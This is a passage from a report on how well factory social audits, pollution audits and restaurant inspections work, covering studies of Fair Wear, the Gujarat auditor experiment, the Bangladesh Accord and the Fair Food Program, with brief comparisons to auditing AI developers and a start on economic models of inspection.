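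At those 43 factories, the average number of violations fell 15 per cent, from 22.1 to 18.8. The improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared when the researchers graded factories by how serious their violations were. But the researchers had no comparison group of factories without codes or audits, so they could not show that the audits caused the improvement. They also had no measure of conditions before the first audit, so they could not count any improvements a factory made to win its first order.

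The average improvement was modest, but many factories got better or worse between audits. Among factories that had been breaking the rules in a given area of the code, the share that did better at the second audit ranged from 21 per cent for working hours to 76 per cent for discrimination. In each area, at least about 10 per cent of factories got worse. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm argue that this creates an "illusion of improvement", because someone who returns to a factory tends to check whether it has fixed the old problems, sees that it often has, and pays less attention to the new ones. In their view, audits can get a violation fixed but can't keep a factory compliant.

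That account is plausible, but some of the movement may come from the auditors. Short and colleagues found that different teams report different numbers of violations at the same factory. A factory near the line between compliance and violation could therefore change category even if nothing changed on the shop floor. With only 43 factories, it is difficult to tell how much of the movement is real.

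### What thorough audits still miss

Fair Wear's auditors found safety violations at all 229 factories, problems with working hours at 88 per cent and problems with wages at 81 per cent. They recorded harassment at only 2 per cent, interference with trade unions at 4 per cent and sex discrimination at 12 per cent. Local groups that the auditors interviewed had named all three as high risks in the countries concerned. The groups' expectations are not measurements, but they matched the auditors' findings well for other kinds of violation, and the groups are unlikely to have been wrong only about the violations that are hardest to see.

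Anner found a similar pattern in hundreds of audits by the Fair Labor Association. Health and safety made up 40 per cent of the violations its auditors detected, and pay, benefits and working hours another 31 per cent. Anner attributed the low number of union-rights violations detected to companies' influence over the association. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm think company influence is not the whole explanation, because unions and campaigners have a strong role at Fair Wear and its auditors rarely found such violations either. More time and greater independence therefore don't seem to be enough for auditors to detect abuses that leave no physical trace.

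Lindholm examined chemical safety at all 229 Fair Wear factories, and auditors had found problems at 43 per cent of them. Chemical safety ought to be much easier because an auditor can see an unlabelled drum and a label costs little, and Lindholm chose the subject partly for those reasons. Missing labels or safety information sheets were the most common problem, at 32 per cent of factories, followed by poor storage at 19 per cent and inadequate protective equipment at 14 per cent.

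Lindholm then used a statistical model to see which factories were likely to get a clean result on chemicals. Factories with one earlier audit, or with two to nine, did not do significantly better than factories with none. For factories with ten or more, the odds of a clean result were about five times as high as for factories with none. Lindholm says people in the industry often consider that much auditing excessive.

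This correlation between factories may reflect which ones keep their customers long enough to be audited ten times, rather than any effect of the tenth audit on safety. Buyers may have dropped less careful factories before then. The model controls for a factory's age and size but not for how long it has supplied its buyer. The lack of a detectable benefit from the first few audits is more informative, because auditors can easily see this hazard and factories can fix it cheaply.

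*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) analysed thousands of audits in 66 countries and found that suppliers were more likely to improve when they faced pressure to comply from their own society, when buyers took a cooperative approach to monitoring, and when auditors were highly trained. Training mattered more where the buyer was cooperative, perhaps because a skilled auditor can explain how to fix a problem and a factory that doesn't fear punishment is more willing to listen. These are also correlations, and buyers may find it easier to cooperate with suppliers that were already going to improve.

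### What compliance is worth to a factory

A cooperative auditor can explain how to comply, but the factory still needs a reason to pay for it. Brands are supposed to provide that reason by rewarding good suppliers with orders and leaving bad ones, but the people who read the audits often don't place the orders. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021), a review of Kuruvilla's book, reports that brands tend to keep their compliance and sourcing departments separate. Sourcing staff who need 50,000 shirts by March can then keep using a factory that compliance staff have flagged.

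In *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018), Distelhorst and Locke used data on more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries to test whether factories gain orders when they come into compliance. They compared the change in orders at these factories with the change at other factories over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend they share. Coming into compliance was associated with an average increase of 4 per cent in annual purchasing, and most of the effect came from the clothing industry.

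For a factory that sells a buyer US$1 million of goods a year, a 4 per cent increase would mean US$40,000 in extra sales. Only part of that is profit, which would have to cover the cost of shorter hours, proper overtime pay or new fire doors, so the reward may often be too small to pay for compliance. Some of the 4 per cent could also have another cause, such as a new manager who improves both working conditions and delivery times.

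The threat of losing orders may work better when the brand actually uses assessment results in its purchasing decisions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories supplying the clothing company Gap that had narrowly failed an assessment with others that had narrowly passed. Factories just either side of the line are likely to be very similar, so if those that failed later improve more, the failing grade is probably the reason. They found that failing grades led to improvement once Gap had tied the grades to its purchasing decisions, but not before.

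This design gives stronger causal evidence than the comparisons of Nike or Fair Wear factories over time. But it applies most directly to factories near the pass mark, and a factory in serious trouble may respond differently. The improvement is also measured by audit grades, which a frightened supplier can raise by hiding violations as well as by fixing them. Stronger penalties therefore make it more important that auditors can detect deception.

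### Work that moves to unaudited sites

These audit records cover only factories that an auditor visited, but a supplier can pass an order to another workshop without telling the brand. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (2021), Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied more than 30,000 clothing orders handled by a global supply chain manager and found that suppliers had subcontracted 36 per cent of them without authorisation.

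The figure comes from one company's orders, so it isn't an estimate for the whole industry. But it shows how little a brand may learn from a clean audit about the people who made its clothes. An honest auditor can find genuine payroll records and open fire exits at a factory while part of the work is done in another building the auditor doesn't know about.

Price pressure was the main factor associated with unauthorised subcontracting, and factories that had done it before were more likely to do it again. The researchers did not vary prices themselves, so this too is a correlation. Even so, their model correctly classified more than 80 per cent of orders in data they had not used to build it. A brand could use its own order records in the same way to decide which suppliers to question before sending inspectors.

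## Experiments on notice, auditor pay and inspection

In the audit records, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, but the records can't show that the payment was the cause. Researchers can settle this kind of question by randomly choosing which sites get a new kind of audit. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the audit caused the difference. The most informative experiment on auditor pay concerns pollution rather than labour.

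### Auditors the plant could not choose

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files false reports.

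Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, but the required sampling and laboratory work cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Technicians from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely the auditors'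 readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the technicians also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

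| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay and back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, as back-checkers measured them | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of dust readings as over the limit, while the back-checkers found 59 per cent. The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who only wanted to please clients would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to take a proper sample.

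Plants in both groups knew the date of the audit, so some may have run their filters harder that day. This could account for part of the gap between audits and back-checks, but it wouldn't easily explain why so many reported readings fell just under the limit.

The reforms cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings that the same firm reported as passing was 18 percentage points lower at the plants assigned to it under the reforms than at its other plants. The drop therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms.

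About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower, on average, at the plants with assigned auditors. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, the standard deviation (how widely readings vary) was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. If the average effect held for that measure, the fall would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

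The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed because the dirtiest plants made the reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since an honest report gave a plant a strong reason to act only if a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

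The researchers introduced the reforms as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the client. Even with back-checks, plants could reward a lenient auditor with more work if auditors weren't randomly assigned. Reported pollution jumped at the plants with assigned auditors just as the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. A rule that changed only who paid an AI developer's auditor would copy one part of the package, and the Gujarat results don't show what that part would achieve alone.

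The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They put the cost at US$1,300 per plant and the benefit at US$7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Twice as many inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also worked with the same regulator to double the rate of state inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of letting its staff decide where to go. Compliance rose only slightly.

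According to the 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, plants in the group with extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for a violation. But the regulator was no more likely to catch the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits reached many plants that were only slightly over the limit, which had little to fear from an inspector. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though that ratio depends on the model's assumptions. The model also suggests that the regulator had poor information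 about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Brands face a similar choice when they schedule audits. A brand that doubles its audits of every supplier may collect many more minor findings without changing much at its worst factories. Auditing the factories it suspects most works better only if the brand has some idea where conditions are worst, and audit reports based on false payrolls are a poor guide.

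### What a warning is worth

The next two studies test advance notice with natural experiments rather than random assignment. In each, an existing rule or routine gives some sites a warning for reasons that have little to do with how well they behave.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures particles in the air at more than 1,000 sites. It lets many of them run only one day in six to save money, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. Because the six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, monitored days should be no cleaner than the rest unless someone is responding to the schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to see how polluted the air was when the monitors were off.

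Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, a small difference similar to that between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been good. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap around the others disappeared after they were retired. Weather or satellite error is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

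The EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory has only a weak reason to cut back on days when the monitors are running. Local governments have a stronger reason, because they face penalties if the county fails. On monitored days, cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less. Issuing more warnings on those days makes the official record show cleaner air than people usually breathe, though the warnings themselves might be sensible on any smoggy day. Some monitors still follow a predictable schedule of one day in three, six or 12, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025).

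Restaurants respond to much shorter warnings. Health inspectors in Las Vegas arrive unannounced, but they may check several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall in one visit. Staff at the first restaurant have almost no warning, while those at the others can hear that an inspector is in the building and have an average of 84 minutes before their own inspection starts.

Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, analysed 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. Inspectors gave the same restaurant 21 per cent more penalty points, and found 31 per cent more critical violations (the kind most directly linked to food poisoning), when it was first in the inspection order than when it came later.

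The difference was mostly in problems that staff can fix quickly. Inspectors found 26 per cent more violations of procedure, such as failing to wash hands, at restaurants they visited first. For faults that take longer to fix, such as bad plumbing or a pest infestation, the difference was only about 5 per cent. A tired inspector would probably have missed some of both kinds. Makofske got similar results after excluding later inspections that began more than an hour into the inspector's shift, and after controlling for each restaurant's previous score. The order of visits wasn't random, but these checks leave few other explanations.

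An earlier study of Los Angeles County, Makofske's *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance* (2019), also found fewer violations on days when inspectors visited several restaurants in the same building. Its data did not show which restaurant was inspected first, so it probably understated the effect of a warning.

Restaurants may also prepare for a particular inspector. In Florida, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than returning ones. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) attributes this partly to restaurants learning what their usual inspector cares about.

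The Las Vegas result may help explain why unannounced visits made so little difference in the factory audit records. If a kitchen can tidy up in 84 minutes, a factory can probably unlock its exits or send a child home during the opening meeting of a SMETA audit. An auditor who went straight to the production floor might see more.

Giving notice can be useful. Northern Nevada Public Health's *Announced Inspections* describes a policy under which restaurants with complex kitchens get an email in the week before their first routine inspection of the year, and all other inspections are unannounced. Inspectors can use the announced visit to see whether a kitchen is able to comply, then return unannounced to see whether it usually does.

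### Buyers who enforced a safety law

After the Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh required factories with at least 50 workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers, but compliance was poor. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 clothing companies that had formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety to test whether foreign buyers could improve compliance.

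The Alliance was introducing its committee programme in stages, so Boudreau could randomly choose 41 factories to start early and 43 to wait. In the early group, committee members got two days of training, and each factory drew up a plan for meeting the law. For six months, each factory had to send proof of each step within two or three days, and the Alliance followed up with phone calls and visits. A factory that kept failing to send proof risked suspension by all 29 buyers at once. The threat was credible, since the Alliance suspended 179 factories during its five and a half years.

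Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly because committees met more often and assessed more risks. An index of safety conditions and awareness, which relied heavily on independent assessors' checks of the factory floor, rose by 0.16. These are small improvements, but Boudreau found no sign that workers lost wages or jobs, or that factories became less productive. A few months after the close monitoring ended, compliance and the safety index were both still higher, but the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant.

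The gains came mostly from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction in the short run. A threat may have little effect on a factory that doesn't know how to organise the required work, although well-managed factories also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

This experiment is closer to brands' own programmes than the work on pollution or restaurants, but its comparison group, the factories that waited, was still under the Alliance's ordinary monitoring. Nearly all of those factories already had a committee on paper. The study therefore measures what intensive enforcement of one rule added to routine enforcement. It doesn't separate the effects of the training, the monitoring and the threat of suspension.

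### What a second inspector can find again

Boudreau could not judge factory safety from recorded injuries alone. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15 per cent, but the official injury registers recorded slightly more injuries, mainly minor ones. A stronger committee encourages workers to report accidents and has a duty to investigate them, so more injuries may be recorded even if factories are safer. A brand that looked only at the registers might have concluded that its programme was causing injuries.

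False answers are another problem. Boudreau notes in the study's supplement that they bias an experiment's results only if the programme changes how willing people are to tell the truth, which a programme that threatens factories with lost orders could easily do. Boudreau tested for this and found no evidence that it had affected the results. A brand reading an ordinary audit report can't run the same test because it has no control group.

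Pollution is easier to verify because a technician can return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement with the same equipment, which is what made Gujarat's back-checks possible. A second auditor in a clothing factory could also recheck fire exits and chemical labels, and sometimes wages if workers have kept their real payslips, as some at V.K. Garment had. But if managers have threatened the workers, the second auditor will probably hear the same rehearsed answers as the first, and their matching reports will look accurate even if the answers were false.

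Paying auditors for accuracy could then backfire. Suppose an auditor wins a worker's trust and records a threat the worker describes, but the back-checker doesn't hear about it. Under a formula like Gujarat's, the better auditor would lose the bonus. Back-checks on coercion would need a more reliable method than the original audit, such as longer interviews away from the factory, but these would still miss workers who had already left.

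The findings on notice should apply to almost anything a manager can change for a day. The result on extra inspections depends more on local circumstances. Gujarat's regulator had some idea which plants were worst and saved its harshest penalties for them, so random visits wasted part of its effort. A brand that punished every violation equally, or had no idea which suppliers were worst, might gain more from visiting at random.

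An AI developer can recheck a stored conversation more easily than a factory auditor can recheck a worker's interview. A second reviewer can read the same words as the first and decide independently whether the customer broke the usage policy. This helps only with violations that the conversation shows.

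## Programmes with binding rules and worker complaints

A brand can usually ignore a bad audit report. After the Rana Plaza collapse, trade unions persuaded many brands to sign a contract that barred them from doing so. A similar arrangement had begun on American tomato farms a few years earlier. Both programmes use inspectors, as ordinary audits do, but they changed who controls the inspectors and what buyers must do with the findings.

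### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year agreement between clothing companies and unions. Forty brands and retailers signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Unions and companies held equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, provided a neutral chair.

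The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. A brand that wanted findings removed, as the Japanese brand in Myanmar did, therefore had no authority over the person who wrote them.

The inspector had two weeks after a visit to send a written report to the managers, the brands, the factory's safety committee and any union there. The report and the factory's repair plan had to be public within six weeks. Each repair had a deadline, and the brands that bought from the factory had to make the factory comply. If repairs closed the building, workers kept their jobs and normal pay for up to six months. Workers could also refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was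 unsafe.

If a factory refused to cooperate, its brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. The brands also had to agree prices that let factories afford the repairs, or help in another way, such as with a loan. They promised their main suppliers roughly the same volume of orders for two years, as long as this was commercially viable and the factory met their requirements. Workers could report dangers to the inspector in confidence.

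Under the Bangladesh Accord, a union that thought a brand had broken its promises could complain to the steering committee and then take the case to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. In 2016, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. The tribunal agreed to hear both cases, but the brands settled before it ruled on liability, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL reported that one brand, whose name remains confidential, agreed to pay US$2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and US$300,000 into a fund for workers.

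Both cases settled within about a year and a half. The V.K. Garment workers, who had no such contract with Tesco, were still waiting after almost four years to learn whether an English court would hear their case. Because both cases settled, no tribunal decided how much a brand must pay to make repairs affordable.

### Gates removed and repairs overdue

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that the Accord's engineers had found 131,953 hazards at 1,621 factories by March 2018 and had confirmed repairs to 97,235 of them, or 74 per cent. In 2013, 97 per cent of the factories had lockable or collapsible gates that made exits unsafe. Five years later, 96.5 per cent of factories had dealt with the problem. Engineers also identified 50 buildings so weak that people had to leave temporarily, and the programme cut off 96 factories that failed to make repairs.

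All this cost about US$11 million a year, or roughly US$6,800 per factory. The money paid for 94 engineers, training and complaint handling, but the cost per factory is still well above the price of an ordinary audit.

The repairs took much longer than planned. In 2018, 1,247 factories were behind schedule and 823 still lacked a fire alarm system that met the code. A successor body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RMG stands for ready-made garments), now runs the inspections. Its *Monthly Report* (2025) shows that only 655 of the council's 1,881 factories had finished every repair identified in their first inspection by November 2025, and says that alarm and sprinkler systems often cause the delay.

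Engineers have also kept finding new hazards on return visits. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 findings up to June 2026, of which 60,413 came from follow-up inspections. Inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81 per cent of all findings. The follow-up findings suggest that the engineers look for new problems as well as checking old ones. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm had worried that repeat audits would only check old ones.

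Without a comparison group, the figures can't show exactly how much the Accord achieved. Some of the improvement came from brands changing which buildings they used. The number of Accord factories in multi-purpose buildings like Rana Plaza fell from 155 to 79 between 2014 and 2018, partly because production moved. Even so, the change from nearly all factories having dangerous gates to very few is far too large to be explained by lenient inspectors. A manager can unlock a gate for a day but can't easily fake its removal when an engineer keeps coming back.

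### What the Accord left alone

Conditions that the contract did not cover improved much less. Anner found that the price American importers paid for Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by 13 per cent after Rana Plaza, and that currency movements and cotton prices did not explain the fall. Factories were paying for new fire doors during the same period. In a survey of 223 suppliers, profit margins were 13 per cent lower in 2016 than in 2011. The minimum wage lost about 6 per cent of its dollar value between 2013 and early 2018, and an index of violations of union rights rose by 12 per cent between 2012 and 2015.

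Workers also complained about problems that the safety programme left out. Of the 13,212 complaints they made between August 2014 and November 2025, two-thirds concerned something other than health and safety. The RMG Sustainability Council normally passes such non-safety complaints to the factory's managers, the brands and the unions. In 2024 it tried handling complaints about matters such as wages, discrimination and union rights itself at 503 factories. Of 330 eligible complaints, it fully resolved 139 and partly resolved 46. It handed 133 unresolved complaints to the brands when the trial ended.

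These numbers can't be turned into a rate of violations, because workers may complain more as they come to trust the system. But individual complaints revealed problems that a visiting auditor would struggle to prove. At a factory called Unique Designers, a worker complained of being fired for serving on the safety committee. Accord staff investigated, agreed, and made the factory take the worker back.

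The Accord was vulnerable to the factory owners it regulated. A Bangladeshi High Court order would have closed its office, according to Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020). In May 2019 the Accord's steering committee and the manufacturers' association agreed to create the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Unions, brands and factory owners have equal representation on its board, so the unions' share fell from a half to a third, as the Clean Clothes Campaign notes. Under the International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023), the owners' side pays half the council's operating costs in 2025 and 2026. This revives the auditee-pays model in a collective form, although no factory chooses its own inspector.

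*Backsliding Toward Disaster* (2025), by Clean Clothes Campaign, Maquila Solidarity Network and Worker Rights Consortium, argues that the owners' power over the council endangers workers' lives. All three groups took part in negotiations over a forerunner of the Accord, so they have a stake in the old structure. The council reports more frequent inspections, with factories now visited every four to five months instead of every eight. But a council captured by the owners might also inspect often, so this doesn't answer the criticism. An independent re-inspection of a random sample of its factories, like Gujarat's back-checks, would be a better test.

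The current Bangladesh agreement runs until 31 December 2026, under a wider framework that renews automatically for three more years. In September 2026, International Accord (2026) reported that 300 brands had signed the framework, with more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

### The Fair Food Program

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, built a similar programme for produce farms. Supermarkets and restaurant chains sign agreements with the Coalition to buy covered produce only from farms that follow a code of conduct drawn up with farmworkers. They also pay a small premium, known as a "penny per pound", which the farms pass on in workers' wages. The programme had 14 of these buyers in 2018, according to the Fair Food Program (2018).

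A separate organisation, the Fair Food Standards Council, audits the farms, interviews workers and answers a complaint line 24 hours a day. If the council suspends a farm, every participating buyer must stop purchasing from it until it fixes the problem and passes a re-entry audit. According to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, growers promise not to retaliate against workers who complain.

With the complaint line, workers don't have to wait for the next audit, and they can call from somewhere their manager can't hear them. Over the programme's first six seasons, the council resolved 53 per cent of cases in under two weeks and 79 per cent in under a month, according to FreshFruitPortal's *U.S.: Fair Food Program releases 2017 annual report*. Speed matters because many pickers will have left the farm by the end of the harvest. However, the figures come from the programme's own report, and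 they don't show whether cases were decided correctly.

Outside experts told ProPublica that the programme had improved conditions, but most farmers have resisted joining. A farm that sells to other customers loses nothing by staying out, so the programme can grow only if more grocery and fast-food chains sign up.

The Accord had more leverage because so much of Bangladesh's export trade depended on its members. Even so, it covered only 1,621 factories in a country with more than 4,000 garment suppliers. Its reach also depended much more on a few large brands than on the rest. By March 2018, 55 per cent of its members had committed to renewing it, and those brands bought from 79 per cent of its factories.

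### What ordinary audits changed in Vietnam

Ordinary audits can do some good even when factories resist or deceive auditors. *The Politics of Code Enforcement and Implementation in Vietnam’s Apparel and Footwear* (Kim, 2013) drew on a survey of 124 factories and interviews with managers, auditors and 111 workers, mostly from 2003 to 2005. Nearly three-quarters of the factories had been through a social audit.

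Vietnam had detailed labour laws at the time but enforced few of them. A union official told Kim that the labour ministry had 356 inspectors for the whole country. One company saved US$187,500 by leaving 3,000 of its 5,000 workers out of social insurance, and paid a fine of US$1,250. Many managers didn't know what the law required.

Auditors told them, because managers found it harder to argue with Vietnamese law than with a foreign brand's preferences. Managers often checked with a government office before giving in. Overtime pay is a good example. The law set overtime at 150 per cent of normal pay and night work at 130 per cent. Factories that knew both rules added the two premiums together and paid 180 per cent for overtime at night, but the ministry multiplied the rates:

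1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95, or 195 per cent

One garment factory paid 150 per cent for all overtime on ordinary working days until auditors demanded 195 per cent at night. A worker there told Kim that her pay for the late hours had suddenly gone up from 4,500 to 5,900 dong an hour. That is a rise of 31 per cent, almost exactly the 30 per cent that a change from the old rate to the correct one would produce.

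Where auditors didn't raise a rule, factories tended to keep breaking it. Sewing workers were legally entitled to 14 days of annual leave, but most factories that offered any gave 12. Most managers Kim interviewed were unaware of the rule, and few mentioned an auditor bringing it up.

Kim also argues that staged audits can have an unintended benefit. One factory gave new workers 20 questions and answers to memorise for a client's audit, including the correct overtime rate and the statement that nobody forced them to work late. Most of the questions concerned legal rights, so the factory was teaching its workers much of what it owed them. Another factory made workers sign a form saying that their overtime was voluntary. One worker, who was not allowed to go home unless she signed, said, "No forced overtime, huh!" Kim expects such experiences to make workers more critical of managers and more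 willing to act.

The evidence on pay and awareness is fairly direct, since managers and workers described specific changes. The claim about coaching is weaker because Kim did not measure whether coached workers later won better conditions than others, and systematic coaching was unusual in the factories studied. Just over half of the 96 workers who answered questions about codes and audits had heard of either, and few saw a code as something they could use. The V.K. Garment workers spoke up only after outside training in labour rights.

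People in the industry make a similar case for keeping audits. An American trade association executive told the Toronto Star that audits had helped reduce child labour, but admitted that "the same issues kept coming up again and again". In 2019 the certification body WRAP made 629 visits to factories it had already certified and found new problems at a third of them. The visits were useful, but they also show how quickly a certificate can go out of date.

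### When the state, unions and the press do their part

A social auditor who cites the law is more persuasive if the government enforces it. Kim, reviewing earlier research, cites a finding by Locke and colleagues that factories comply better with codes of conduct in countries with a stronger rule of law. Amengual found that state and private inspectors in the Dominican Republic reinforced each other's work. In Mexico, a labour organisation helped workers get a remedy through the state after a private process had begun.

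Hugill and colleagues found that suppliers improve more under pressure from their own society, which supports the same conclusion. Unions can tell an auditor what happened after the last visit, and newspapers can make a finding harder to ignore.

But good rules in both codes and national law aren't enough. In Indonesia, both protected the right to join a union, yet Bartley found that neither private auditors nor the state enforced it. Private audits can also weaken public enforcement, as Intertek's summaries did in the V.K. Garment case. American brands once offered their own codes and monitoring to win exemptions from a law on joint liability for their contractors' violations.

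The comparisons between countries are correlations. Countries with honest courts are often richer, with better-managed factories and workers who can more easily find another job. Any of these could improve compliance without help from the auditors.

### Which features mattered

| | Ordinary social audit | Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Fair Food Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the inspector | The brand, a supplier or the factory hires an audit firm | A committee of unions and brands appoints an independent inspector | A dedicated monitoring organisation |
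| What the public sees | Usually nothing | Each factory's report and repair plan | Regular reports on growers' compliance, with complaint totals |
| What buyers must do about a refusal | Each buyer decides | Warn the factory, then stop buying | Stop buying during a suspension |
| Help with the cost | Usually none | Prices, loans or other support for repairs | A premium that goes to workers |
| Complaints between visits | Depends on the brand or factory | A confidential channel for safety | A 24-hour line |

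In both programmes, the inspected site doesn't choose its inspector, results are published, and workers can complain with protection against retaliation. Buyers provide some money and have promised in advance to act together, and workers' organisations have enough power to hold them to their promises.

Anner reasonably credits the Accord's success to this combination. But the features were introduced together, so it's unclear how much each contributed or whether a cheaper version would be enough. The modest gains at the Alliance's factories in Boudreau's experiment suggest that collective buyer pressure can bring some improvement in a company-run programme, but they don't show that such a programme could match the Accord.

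Timing also complicates the comparison. Labour groups were already discussing a binding safety agreement with brands before Rana Plaza collapsed. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap helped draft the text but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own programme instead. The building collapsed six months later, and dozens of brands soon signed a binding agreement. The brands, the factories and the Bangladeshi government were all under intense public scrutiny, and the government changed its labour law. Factories might have made some of the repairs under any programme that began that year.

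The complaint channel may be the hardest feature to copy for AI. A garment worker knows which factory locked the exit, but the victim of an AI-written scam usually can't tell which company's model wrote the message, or whose customer sent it. Employees of an AI developer are closer to the garment worker's position, so whistleblower protections matter for audits of developers.

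## What models of inspection predict for AI

Economists have modelled inspection since the 1960s, usually with criminals, polluters or tax evaders in mind. Their models show how each party would behave if it considered only costs, odds and its own financial interest. They don't describe any real factory or AI company, but we can use them to derive predictions about AI developers, their customers and their auditors, and to say what evidence would refute those predictions.

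### The price of breaking a rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as an economic choice. On this view, a firm complies with a rule when compliance costs less than the penalty it can expect for a violation:

C < p × d × L

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of a visit, d is the chance that the visit detects the violation, and L is what the firm loses if it is caught. The condition assumes that the firm knows the rule, can estimate the odds and cares only about money.

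The chance of catching a violation is the chance that an inspector checks the right place multiplied by the chance that the check detects it, so frequent visits achieve little if each one misses most violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 data controls and spots 80 per cent of the faults in those eight. The auditor has a 32 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.8) of finding any particular fault. Over three yearly audits, that chance rises to about 69 per cent if the company never fixes the fault. The book recommends improving detection and choosing better what to check over simply adding auditors.

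An AI developer can run an automated check on every request that reaches its servers, which puts p close to 1. But L may be tiny. If a scammer can open a new account in a few minutes, losing the old one hardly matters, no matter how good the detection is.

Buyers can raise L by acting together. Caro et al. (2021) modelled two buyers who share their audit reports and both penalise a supplier that fails either audit. Developers could similarly share the names of customers they have banned, but a customer whom one developer banned by mistake would then lose much more.

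### Paying to hide

A firm that expects an inspection can comply, break the rule openly, or break it and hide the evidence. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) traces some of the deception in clothing factories to the fear of losing a buyer.

These numbers are illustrative. Complying costs the firm 100, and a visit is certain (p = 1). The table shows the total cost of violating, which is the cost of hiding plus the expected penalty.

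| | Cost of hiding | Chance of detection | Total cost if L = 400 | Total cost if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
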